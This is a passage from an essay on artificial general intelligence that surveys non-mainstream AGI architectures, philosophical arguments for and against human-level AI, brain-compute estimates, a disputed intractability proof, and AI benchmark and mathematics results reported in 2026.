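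**NARS.** Wang starts from the opposite assumption, that a mind never has enough knowledge or time. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) attaches two numbers to every belief. The first, frequency, is the share of the evidence that supports the belief. The second, confidence, depends on the amount of evidence, and with the usual setting it is *n*/(*n* + 1) for *n* pieces of evidence. After ten swans, nine of them white, "swans are white" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. After a single white swan, the frequency would be 1 but the confidence only 0.5. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can revise any belief the system has formed from experience, which is why Wang calls it "non-axiomatic".

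NARS combines beliefs to reach new ones. From "robins are birds" and "birds fly" it concludes that robins fly, with less confidence than in either premise. It cannot follow up every combination, so it gives each belief and task a priority and usually works on those with high priority. When memory runs short, it discards low-priority items. NARS can give its best answer so far at any moment and replace it if further inference produces a better one.

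NARS has worked in small demonstrations. Patrick Hammer and colleagues used it with street cameras to flag dangers such as pedestrians in the road. At AGI-25, Robert Johansson, Hammer and Tony Lofthouse reported an experiment modelled on psychologists' tests of human reasoning. They trained NARS on a few pairs of symbols that counted as "same" or "opposite", and it worked out the relations between other pairs. For example, if A is the opposite of B and B is the opposite of C, then A and C are the same. The experiment is a good test of whether a system can reason from very little experience, which is what NARS is designed to do, but it provides little evidence about whether NARS could learn a profession.

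**OpenCog Hyperon.** Goertzel doubts that any one algorithm will be enough for AGI. Hyperon, the successor to his earlier system OpenCog, keeps facts, goals and programs in a single network called the Atomspace, where several algorithms can read and change them. One reasons with uncertain facts, and another improves programs by a process like evolution. Neural networks, including LLMs, can add knowledge. A separate mechanism selects which parts of the network to focus on. Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, stores its programs in the same network, so the system can inspect and rewrite its own code.

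Each algorithm is meant to help when another gets stuck, which Goertzel calls "cognitive synergy". For example, a Hyperon robot might have to fetch a cup in an unfamiliar kitchen. Its reasoning algorithm can't make a plan without a location for the cups. A language model could suggest the cupboard above the sink, and the Atomspace would record this as an uncertain fact that the reasoning algorithm could use in a plan. If the cupboard turned out to be full of plates, the system would rate that location as less likely.

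The older OpenCog controlled animated pets that learned tricks in a virtual world and supplied part of the conversation software for the humanoid robot Sophia. Goertzel presented Hyperon at AGI-25 as "a practical path" to AGI, but the evidence so far consists of software tools and small experiments. The central claim is that algorithms sharing a memory will help each other, which Goertzel calls synergy. Nobody has shown this at scale, and such algorithms can also interfere with each other.

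John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar in the early 1980s, two decades before the AGI community existed. It is the best known of the cognitive architectures, which specify the fixed parts of a mind, such as its memory systems and its way of making decisions, but not its knowledge. Soar holds its current situation in a working memory. If-then rules that match the situation suggest possible actions and compare them, and Soar picks one. If the rules give no clear winner, Soar treats the deadlock as a new problem to solve. It then stores the solution as a new rule, so next time it can act at once.

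Soar has the strongest practical record of the four. In a large American military exercise in 1997, Soar programs flew hundreds of simulated aircraft missions. Later versions have learned simple games and household tasks from a person's instructions in restricted English. Its weakness is that people have to write much of its starting knowledge by hand, and the programs in the military exercise needed thousands of rules. LLMs get far broader but less reliable knowledge from text.

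None of these systems can attempt nearly as wide a range of tasks as an ordinary chatbot. But they have had a tiny fraction of the money and computing power that chatbots have, which is one reason nobody can tell whether the designs would work if someone paid to scale them up.

### How the aim spread

The clearest link between the community and the big AI companies is Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter and in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. OpenAI, founded in 2015, later adopted AGI as its goal and defined the term in its charter. By September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said of AGI, "I do think we're there."

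The companies adopted the community's aim of building AGI but few of its methods. LLMs use a neural network design called the transformer, which Google researchers presented in 2017 at NeurIPS, another of the large mainstream conferences. Almost nothing in LLMs comes from NARS, OpenCog or Soar.

AIXI is a partial exception. Its first half is a perfect predictor, and predicting data well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter, tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). A DeepMind language model trained mostly on text compressed patches of photographs to about 43% of their original size, compared with about 59% for the standard image format PNG. So one can see pre-training as a crude, practical version of AIXI's search for short explanations. But researchers recognized this connection after the models worked, and the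 models' developers did not need AIXI to build them.

Some institutes outside the companies also explicitly pursue AGI. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu has led the government-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence since 2020. He compares LLMs to parrots, which repeat what they hear, and wants machines more like crows, which solve new problems after seeing very little. In 2024 his institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated child who lives in a virtual home and acts on built-in needs and values. If someone spills milk, she can fetch a cloth without being told. The institute compared her abilities with those of a three- or four-year-old, but a few household scenes cover only a small part of what a child of that age can do.

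Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 2015, bases its design on the brain. Its researchers describe what each brain region does and how the regions connect, and aim to build a software module for each region and connect the modules in the same way. Many teams can work separately on this fixed design, but the work depends on neuroscientists, who do not yet know what many of the regions compute. The researchers have published specifications and models of individual regions but have not built a complete system.

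Both institutes have ties to the AGI Society's conference. Zhu co-wrote one of the 2025 papers, and Koichi Takahashi, a senior figure in the Japanese group, co-wrote another, on AIXI-style agents.

### The community and language models

In the Chainwire press release for AGI-26, Goertzel said that "serious AGI researchers" know that larger LLMs alone will fall short of human-level AGI. He expects further breakthroughs, possibly soon. His claim about LLMs is weak evidence of a consensus, because he cites no poll and could dismiss anyone who disagrees as not serious. The claim is also hard to test, since the companies no longer rely on scaling alone and Hyperon itself includes a role for LLMs.

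The conference papers suggest that much of the community is working on something other than large language models (LLMs). Of the 72 titles from 2025 in dblp's *18th AGI 2025* and its second part, four mention language models and twelve mention consciousness. Titles give an undercount, because a paper can use an LLM without mentioning it in the title. Still, four is a small number given that LLMs dominated nearly every other discussion of AGI by August 2025.

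One of the four takes a more useful approach than dismissal or enthusiasm. In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird list solutions that designers of older architectures repeatedly arrived at, such as a cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and then look for them in LLM agents. Some are already there, often because developers reinvented them. The missing ones suggest where the agents are likely to be weak. On this view, decades of work on systems like Soar may be most valuable as a checklist for people building other kinds of systems.

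The AGI Society responded to Huang's and Brockman's claims with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, but gives no verdict. One is the "coffee test", in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Another requires a robot to earn a university degree. Neither Huang nor Brockman had named a test or definition, and the society points out that no test is generally accepted.

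GPT-6 Astra's strongest result came from ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. These results are evidence against the view that such systems only repeat their training data. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and many of the other proposed tests had not been tried on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also just put forward a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra only helped to formalise and check it, so the society warns against counting the proof as evidence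 of what GPT-6 Astra can do.

Mainstream researchers have mostly ignored the community and seldom tried to refute its claims. Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a researcher on the "lunatic fringe", and that he still met with eye-rolling at conferences in 2010. The subject has since become respectable. In August 2025 IJCAI, one of the oldest general AI conferences, held a panel called *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025). Its four speakers included Yoshua Bengio, and none of them sits on the AGI Society's board. Leading figures such as Bengio, Richard Sutton and Peter Norvig have also spoken at the society's own conference, though this does not mean they have adopted its methods.

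Mainstream AI researchers were wrong to treat AGI as an embarrassing goal, and the AGI community deserves credit for taking it seriously when that was bad for a career. Its record on methods is much weaker, because the rapid progress of the 2020s came from neural networks that other people built. Members who give a date for AGI are therefore experts on what general intelligence might require, but not necessarily on how fast the companies' systems are improving.

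## Whether human-level AI is possible in principle

AGI researchers mostly take it for granted that people could build a human-level machine. Some philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists deny it, and if they are right, every forecast that gives a date for AGI is wrong. The usual argument for possibility starts from the brain:

1. Human intelligence is the work of a physical brain.
2. A computer can calculate everything the brain does that matters for performance.
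3. People can build a computer that is large and fast enough.
4. People can find a program that makes this computer perform at human level.

If all four premises are true, people can build AGI, though they might take centuries or decide not to.

Alan Turing set out much of this case in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed judging a machine by whether a questioner could tell its typed answers from a person's. He pointed out that a digital computer with enough memory can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of separate states. The nervous system is not such a machine, because its signals vary continuously, but Turing thought a computer could approximate it closely enough that the questioner would not notice. He guessed that the brain stores between 10^10 and 10^15 bits. He calculated that about sixty programmers could write a program to pass the test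 in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program like a child's mind and then teach it.

Chalmers (2010) gave a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity*. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be at least as intelligent as an average human. Emulating a brain means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers concluded that human-level AI will arrive within centuries unless something such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest stops people from building it. He thought it more likely than not before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, because every route to AI had turned out to be harder than its pioneers expected.

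### Whether the brain is only a machine

The argument fails if a non-physical part of the mind helps control what people say and do. Descartes held a view like this. Chalmers has some sympathy with the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical steers the brain. Every other organ consists of parts that obey physical laws. Damage to particular regions of the brain also takes away particular abilities, such as speech or the recognition of faces, as one would expect if the brain produces those abilities.

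Chalmers does not consider the matter entirely settled. But even if Descartes was right that the mind has a non-physical part, AGI would be impossible only if engineers could not reproduce or replace what that part contributes.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, accepted that people have brains but denied that any computer program could match what mathematicians do. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let *S* be a set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply and that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a sentence *G* of arithmetic that in effect means "*S* cannot prove *G*". If *S* never contradicts itself, it cannot prove *G*, and so *G* is true. Lucas and Penrose then argue roughly as follows:

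1. Suppose that some program *S* can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove.
2. If *S* is consistent, there is a sentence *G* that *S* cannot prove.
3. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that *G* is true.
4. She can therefore prove something that *S* cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
5. So no program can prove exactly what she can.

Most critics think that step 3 fails. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *G* is true *if S is consistent*, and *S* can prove that much too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *S* is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. A program equivalent to the mathematician's whole mathematical mind would be enormous, and she would have no way to check that it never produces a contradiction. She can't simply trust her own reasoning either. The logician Gottlob Frege was confident in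 his axioms until 1902, when Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

*Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure" to find out what is true. Because of the word "knowably", this conclusion is compatible with most of what his critics argue. A mathematician could still be running a program that is sound but too complicated for anyone to verify, or one that is very good but occasionally wrong. The second possibility is quite plausible, since real mathematicians are occasionally wrong.

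If the argument worked, it would show that no ordinary computer can fully match a mathematician, but it would not rule out every machine. Penrose thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Chalmers replies that engineers could in principle build a device that exploits the same processes. Existing quantum computers would not be enough, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything they can, only more slowly. Penrose's proposal requires undiscovered physics. The AI proofs of 2026 also make the argument less important for forecasting. Even if mathematicians can recognize some truths that programs cannot, programs evidently do not need that ability to solve famous open problems.

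### Skill, bodies and complex systems

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI research of his day, which tried to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. He argued that skilled people do not work this way. A good driver brakes when she sees that the car in front is too close, without calculating when to do it. People acquire this know-how by practising with a body, in a world where things matter to them, and they also rely on it to know what to ignore. A rule-following program would need a rule for deciding which rules are relevant, then another rule for applying that one, and so on without end.

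Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was criticising, whose designers never managed to write down enough common sense. But his argument is about explicit rules, and Chalmers points out that he left open the possibility that the brain is a mechanical system of another type, such as a neural network. Today's networks learn skills from practice, without anyone writing the skills down. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself, and nobody can fully state as rules how it judges which moves deserve attention.

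Dreyfus's point about the body holds up better. A system that has never lifted or dropped anything may lack knowledge that people use all the time, even in desk work. But this would be a reason to give AI a robotic or simulated body, not to think AGI is impossible. At most, the objection rules out building AGI without a body and shows that the other approaches are hard.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, claim that human-level AI is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and body together. Such a system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts change how they affect each other, and it never settles into a stable pattern. They say nobody can write equations that describe such a system well enough to predict it. They conclude that no computer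 can have human intelligence, because a computer can run only what someone can describe mathematically.

AGI does not require predicting a person's behaviour in detail, which nobody will ever be able to do. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, because tiny measurement errors grow too fast, but a weather model can still produce a year of realistic Parisian weather. Similarly, an AI lawyer has to draft contracts as well as a human lawyer does, but it doesn't have to predict the exact words a particular lawyer would choose. Real brains are noisy too, and a simulated brain that drifted away from the original after a second because of one misplaced nerve signal could still be just as intelligent.

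Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a machine still has to learn from examples, and that examples from an ever-changing system never represent its future. This is a real difficulty, since an AI that learned from last decade's contracts may misjudge a new type of dispute. But human lawyers also learn from the past and can handle new disputes, so the difficulty can't be insurmountable for every physical system. One chapter of their book, which came out a few months before ChatGPT, argues that machines will not master human language. Chatbots still make mistakes that people would not, so a defender can say that they have not *mastered* language, but they converse far better than one would expect if the argument were sound.

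### Performance without understanding

John Searle's Chinese room, probably the best-known argument against AI, is about whether a computer can understand, not what it can do. Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to pass out other characters. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Yet he understands no Chinese, and he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

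The standard reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room. He would then be the whole system, and still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his brain would be running two minds, and that the English-speaking one is unaware of what the other understands. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

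Searle's Chinese room argument makes little difference to a forecaster, because Searle has to assume that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A room that could also keep a company's accounts and plan experiments would meet most definitions of AGI, whether or not anything in it understood. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and adds that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they were not conscious. The Chinese room does not support the separate objection, which concerns ability, that a system without understanding is bound to make mistakes that reveal the lack. Searle also thought that some machines can think, since he counted the brain as a machine.

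### How much computation a brain needs

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made the most thorough attempt to put a number on the hardware. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. His unit is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. One operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. He used four methods:

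- **Model the mechanism.** Count the signals in the brain and estimate how much arithmetic a computer needs to reproduce the effect of each one.
- **Scale up from one part.** Find a part of the brain whose job computers can already do approximately, such as the retina, and multiply by the size of the rest.
- **Use the energy budget.** The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. This gives a ceiling on how much computing the brain can be doing.
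- **Use communication.** Infer computing capacity from how fast information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly.

He trusts the first method most. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds on average, so the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

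The energy method uses the brain's power consumption to limit how much computing it can do. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations than that each second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that neuroscientists have no consensus. The experts he consulted may also have leaned towards low figures, since they were the ones willing to discuss the question. But the most efficient program for a task may work nothing like a brain and need much less computing power.

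In 2020, $10,000 bought a chip that performed 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them, for about $100,000, would have reached Carlsmith's 10^15. Nvidia's B200, which came into wide use in 2025, performs about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in AI. Dividing each estimate by that figure gives the number of chips:

| Estimate for one brain | FLOP/s | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 10^13 | Less than a hundredth of one |
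| Probably enough | 10^15 | About half of one |
| High end of the range | 10^17 | About 45 |
| Less than a 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | About 450,000 |

Even the last figure is comparable to the number of chips in the largest AI data centres. But Carlsmith warns that memory and the speed of moving data can matter just as much as arithmetic. A program that stored one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes of memory. A B200 holds about 0.19 terabytes, so storing the data would take over 500 chips, even though half a chip could do the brain's arithmetic. Companies own far more than 500 chips, so this raises the cost of the machine but doesn't make it impossible.

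Creating a capable system also takes much more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needed a billion times as much computation to train as to label one picture. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs roughly 10^24 operations by the age of 30. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, some twenty times as many, yet GPT-4 scored only 27% on the test of human abilities by Hendrycks and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favors the brain, because a baby's brain starts with a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Still, if Carlsmith's central estimate is anywhere near right, GPT-4 fell short because of its program and training, not because the hardware was too small.

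### Finding the program

Chalmers also thought that software was the main obstacle, and argued from evolution that people could overcome it. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, with no foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to do the same much faster.

The weak point of this argument is that human intelligence may have evolved by luck. Any species that wonders how it evolved must have evolved, even if such species arise on only one planet in a trillion. The existence of humans therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of how easily evolution does so. Chalmers accepts that someone could resist the argument this way, but he thinks the argument makes at least an initial case for his conclusion.

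Copying a brain would avoid the search for a program, but it would be a huge task. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation would need, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. These obstacles suggest that brain emulation will take a long time, but they don't suggest that it is impossible.

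### A claimed proof that machine learning cannot get there

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody will find the program in practice, at least by machine learning. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a program for human-level intelligence exists. Their claim is that finding it is *intractable*, which means that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. A method that takes 2^*n* steps is an example. With *n* = 300, which is about as many bits as 38 characters of text, it would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

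The theorem is about a fictional engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has everything a real engineer lacks. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She draws as many examples as she likes of a situation together with something a human might do in it. From these she must find a program *A* of limited length that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*(*s*)] ≥ |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

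- *s* is a situation, written as a string of at most *n* bits.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*(*s*) is the set of those that a human might show in situation *s*.
- |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| is the chance of picking a human behaviour at random.
- *ε*(*n*) is a small margin. It may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

This requirement is very weak. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a human might show 10 of them, a random guess is right 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

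The proof works by contradiction, and it relies on a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved to be hard in 2022. The puzzle supplies examples that each pair a string *x* with a single bit *y*. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program always predicts *y* from *x*, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. van Rooij and colleagues reason like this:

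1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that always meets her goal.
2. Give it the examples from Hirahara's puzzle, with each *x* as a "situation" and each *y* as a "behaviour".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect short program exists. If not, no short program works.
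5. This would be a fast solution to Hirahara's puzzle, which has no fast solution. So the learning method cannot exist.

Step 5 depends on an assumption that nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. The assumption is related to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but differs from people in an enormous number of situations. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece. They argue that someone who could make all the pieces and join them quickly would have solved the intractable problem.

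### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a problem in which the examples come from human behaviour, but their proof lets them come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Step 2 needs this change because Hirahara's examples have nothing to do with people. So the proof shows that no fast method can learn from *every* source of examples, which is roughly what computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It does not show that human behaviour is a source that no fast method can learn from.

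Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can feasibly learn to label these pictures, which computers learned to do in 2012. The proof would apply equally to telling bright pictures from dark ones, which a beginner can program by averaging the pixels.

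Human behaviour has much structure that a learning method can use. People playing chess nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English rarely produce random letters. The output of a good cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles data beyond recognition, has no pattern that any known method can learn. The theorem covers both cases, and the difficulty it establishes may come entirely from sources like the hash function. Guerzhoy compares using the theorem to conclude that human behaviour is hard to learn with calling a logic puzzle hard because some puzzles of its kind are hard, even though many are easy.

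He considers three ways to repair the proof and finds an obstacle to each. The first is to prove the result for human behaviour itself, but that would require an exact mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. The second is to find some part of human behaviour that no method can learn. For example, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no method could learn to predict the result without the key. But no human observer could either, so we would learn nothing interesting about AGI from the failure. Finally, a proof would have to account for the fact that every real learning method learns some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first succeeded with ImageNet had a design that suited photographs. A design that suits human behaviour may exist even if a blind search for the right program would take impractically long.

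Guerzhoy's objection refutes the claimed proof that AGI by machine learning is infeasible. He acknowledges that it does not prove AGI is feasible this way. Learning to match people may be intractable for reasons that nobody has yet expressed mathematically.

The conclusions of van Rooij and colleagues have two further problems. First, the paper defines success as behaving like a human, whereas AGI only has to perform as well as one. The best chess programs choose moves that no human would, and this makes them better players. Second, Dr Ingenia learns only from examples of human behaviour, so the theorem does not cover machines that learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did from the results of its own games.

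The two sides still disagree. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In the same year van Rooij and Guest published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which Radboud University presented as a warning against using AI models as shortcuts in the study of the mind. In the main text they repeat that AGI through machine learning is intractable and add that the sun will die out before it is achieved, but they do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

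In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) points out that evolution, a physical process, has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP.

The argument from evolution does not quite show that making human-level minds is tractable, because intractability concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, and evolution solved only one problem of one size, with a whole planet and billions of years to do it. The argument does cast doubt on the broadest claim by van Rooij and colleagues, that making human-level minds is intractable by any means. It does not affect their narrower claim, about learning from records of human behaviour, because evolution did not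 learn that way. The narrower claim could still be true, but it needs a proof that uses some fact about human behaviour, and the published proof uses none.

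## Whether present methods can reach it

No known argument rules out AGI in principle, but AI companies could still be building the wrong kind of machine. In early 2025, most of the AI researchers who answered a well-known survey thought so. AI systems have since gained some of the abilities that critics said they lacked, so researchers can now check several of the critics' arguments against results.

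### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 researchers and surveyed the society's wider community. Of those who rated the chance that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

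AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew similar shares, the 76% figure is based on only about 150 to 260 people, who were probably more interested in AGI than the rest.

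The phrase "current AI approaches" could mean LLMs, neural networks in general, or everything researchers were then doing. A respondent who doubted that a larger GPT-4 would be an AGI was making a much weaker claim than one who doubted all of machine learning. News reports tended to assume the narrowest meaning. TechSpot described the result as a judgement about adding computing power and data to current models. Fortune (2025) presented it as support for the claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up LLMs would not be enough for human-level AI.

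The phrase has become even less clear since. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, while the panel was still working. Companies now do far more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models reason for much longer and run them in teams of agents. If these changes count as scaling up the approaches of early 2025, the respondents were judging the systems of late 2026. If they count as new approaches, the respondents may have been right that scaling was not enough, but the new approaches came very quickly.

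About 62% of respondents thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Researchers can doubt scaling and still be confident that AGI will come. In a different survey of AI researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That question did not mention a method or a date.

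AAAI does not appear to have repeated its survey. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents only a video discussion of the AGI chapter. The closest thing to an update is the November 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which a Stanford institute convenes a panel every five years. According to Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but thinks shortages of data and computing power are now shifting progress towards reasoning and towards computation at the time of use. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models.

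The AI100 panel reached twelve main conclusions, and none is that AGI is out of reach. The panel notes that few people in 2021 predicted the AI of 2026, and it expects equally large surprises by 2031 if the pace continues. Its work is not fully independent of the AAAI report, because Michael Wooldridge chaired the AI100 panel and sat on AAAI's, and Peter Norvig contributed to both.

### Unfamiliar problems

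François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Critics of LLMs built an argument on this:

1. A general intelligence must solve problems unlike any it has met.
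2. An LLM answers by recombining patterns from its training data.
3. Recombining old patterns fails when a problem is new enough.
4. More training data adds patterns but does not remove this weakness.

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 76% within the test's cost limit and 88% with much more computation. Step 4 of the argument was therefore right about larger pre-training runs, which had hardly helped, but wrong about the methods that came next.

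The same thing happened twice more, and faster. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3% on a harder set of puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same set in November 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the game-like ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

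Companies may have trained their models on similar games, which would make these games more familiar to the models than they look. The games are also simpler than most jobs, and it is clearer when a player has succeeded. But an entire class of problems went from nearly impossible to solved in less than a year, so it is no longer plausible that these systems fail whenever a problem is new. The results are weaker evidence against Chollet's concern about efficiency, because a person can learn one game without training on thousands of others. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to build systems that learn from much less data.

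Gary Marcus has made a related argument since the 1990s, that neural networks do well close to their training data and badly far from it, and need symbolic components to reason reliably. He still held this view in 2026, when he, Quattrociocchi and Capraro replied to Chen and colleagues. His prediction about what LLMs alone would fail to do has held up poorly, but his preferred design has done better. Many of the best AI systems now write programs, which are sets of explicit symbolic rules, then run them and use the results.

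### New ideas

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) that LLMs would make excellent students but poor scientists. He reasoned that training rewards a model for giving the answer that is likely given existing knowledge, while a breakthrough often begins with a question or answer that seems wrong given that knowledge. If both premises hold, better training should make a model even better at giving answers that agree with existing knowledge.

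The mathematics of 2026 is the best test so far:

- **Navier–Stokes.** On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to this Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
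- **The Riemann hypothesis.** In November AI proved this conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out.
- **The invariant subspace problem.** On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample by one of its models, according to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026). It shows that some well-behaved operations on an infinite-dimensional space leave no smaller closed part of the space intact, apart from the trivial case of zero.
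- **The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** An internal OpenAI model disproved it in papers dated 4 December, as GeekRadar reported that month. It constructed shapes that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

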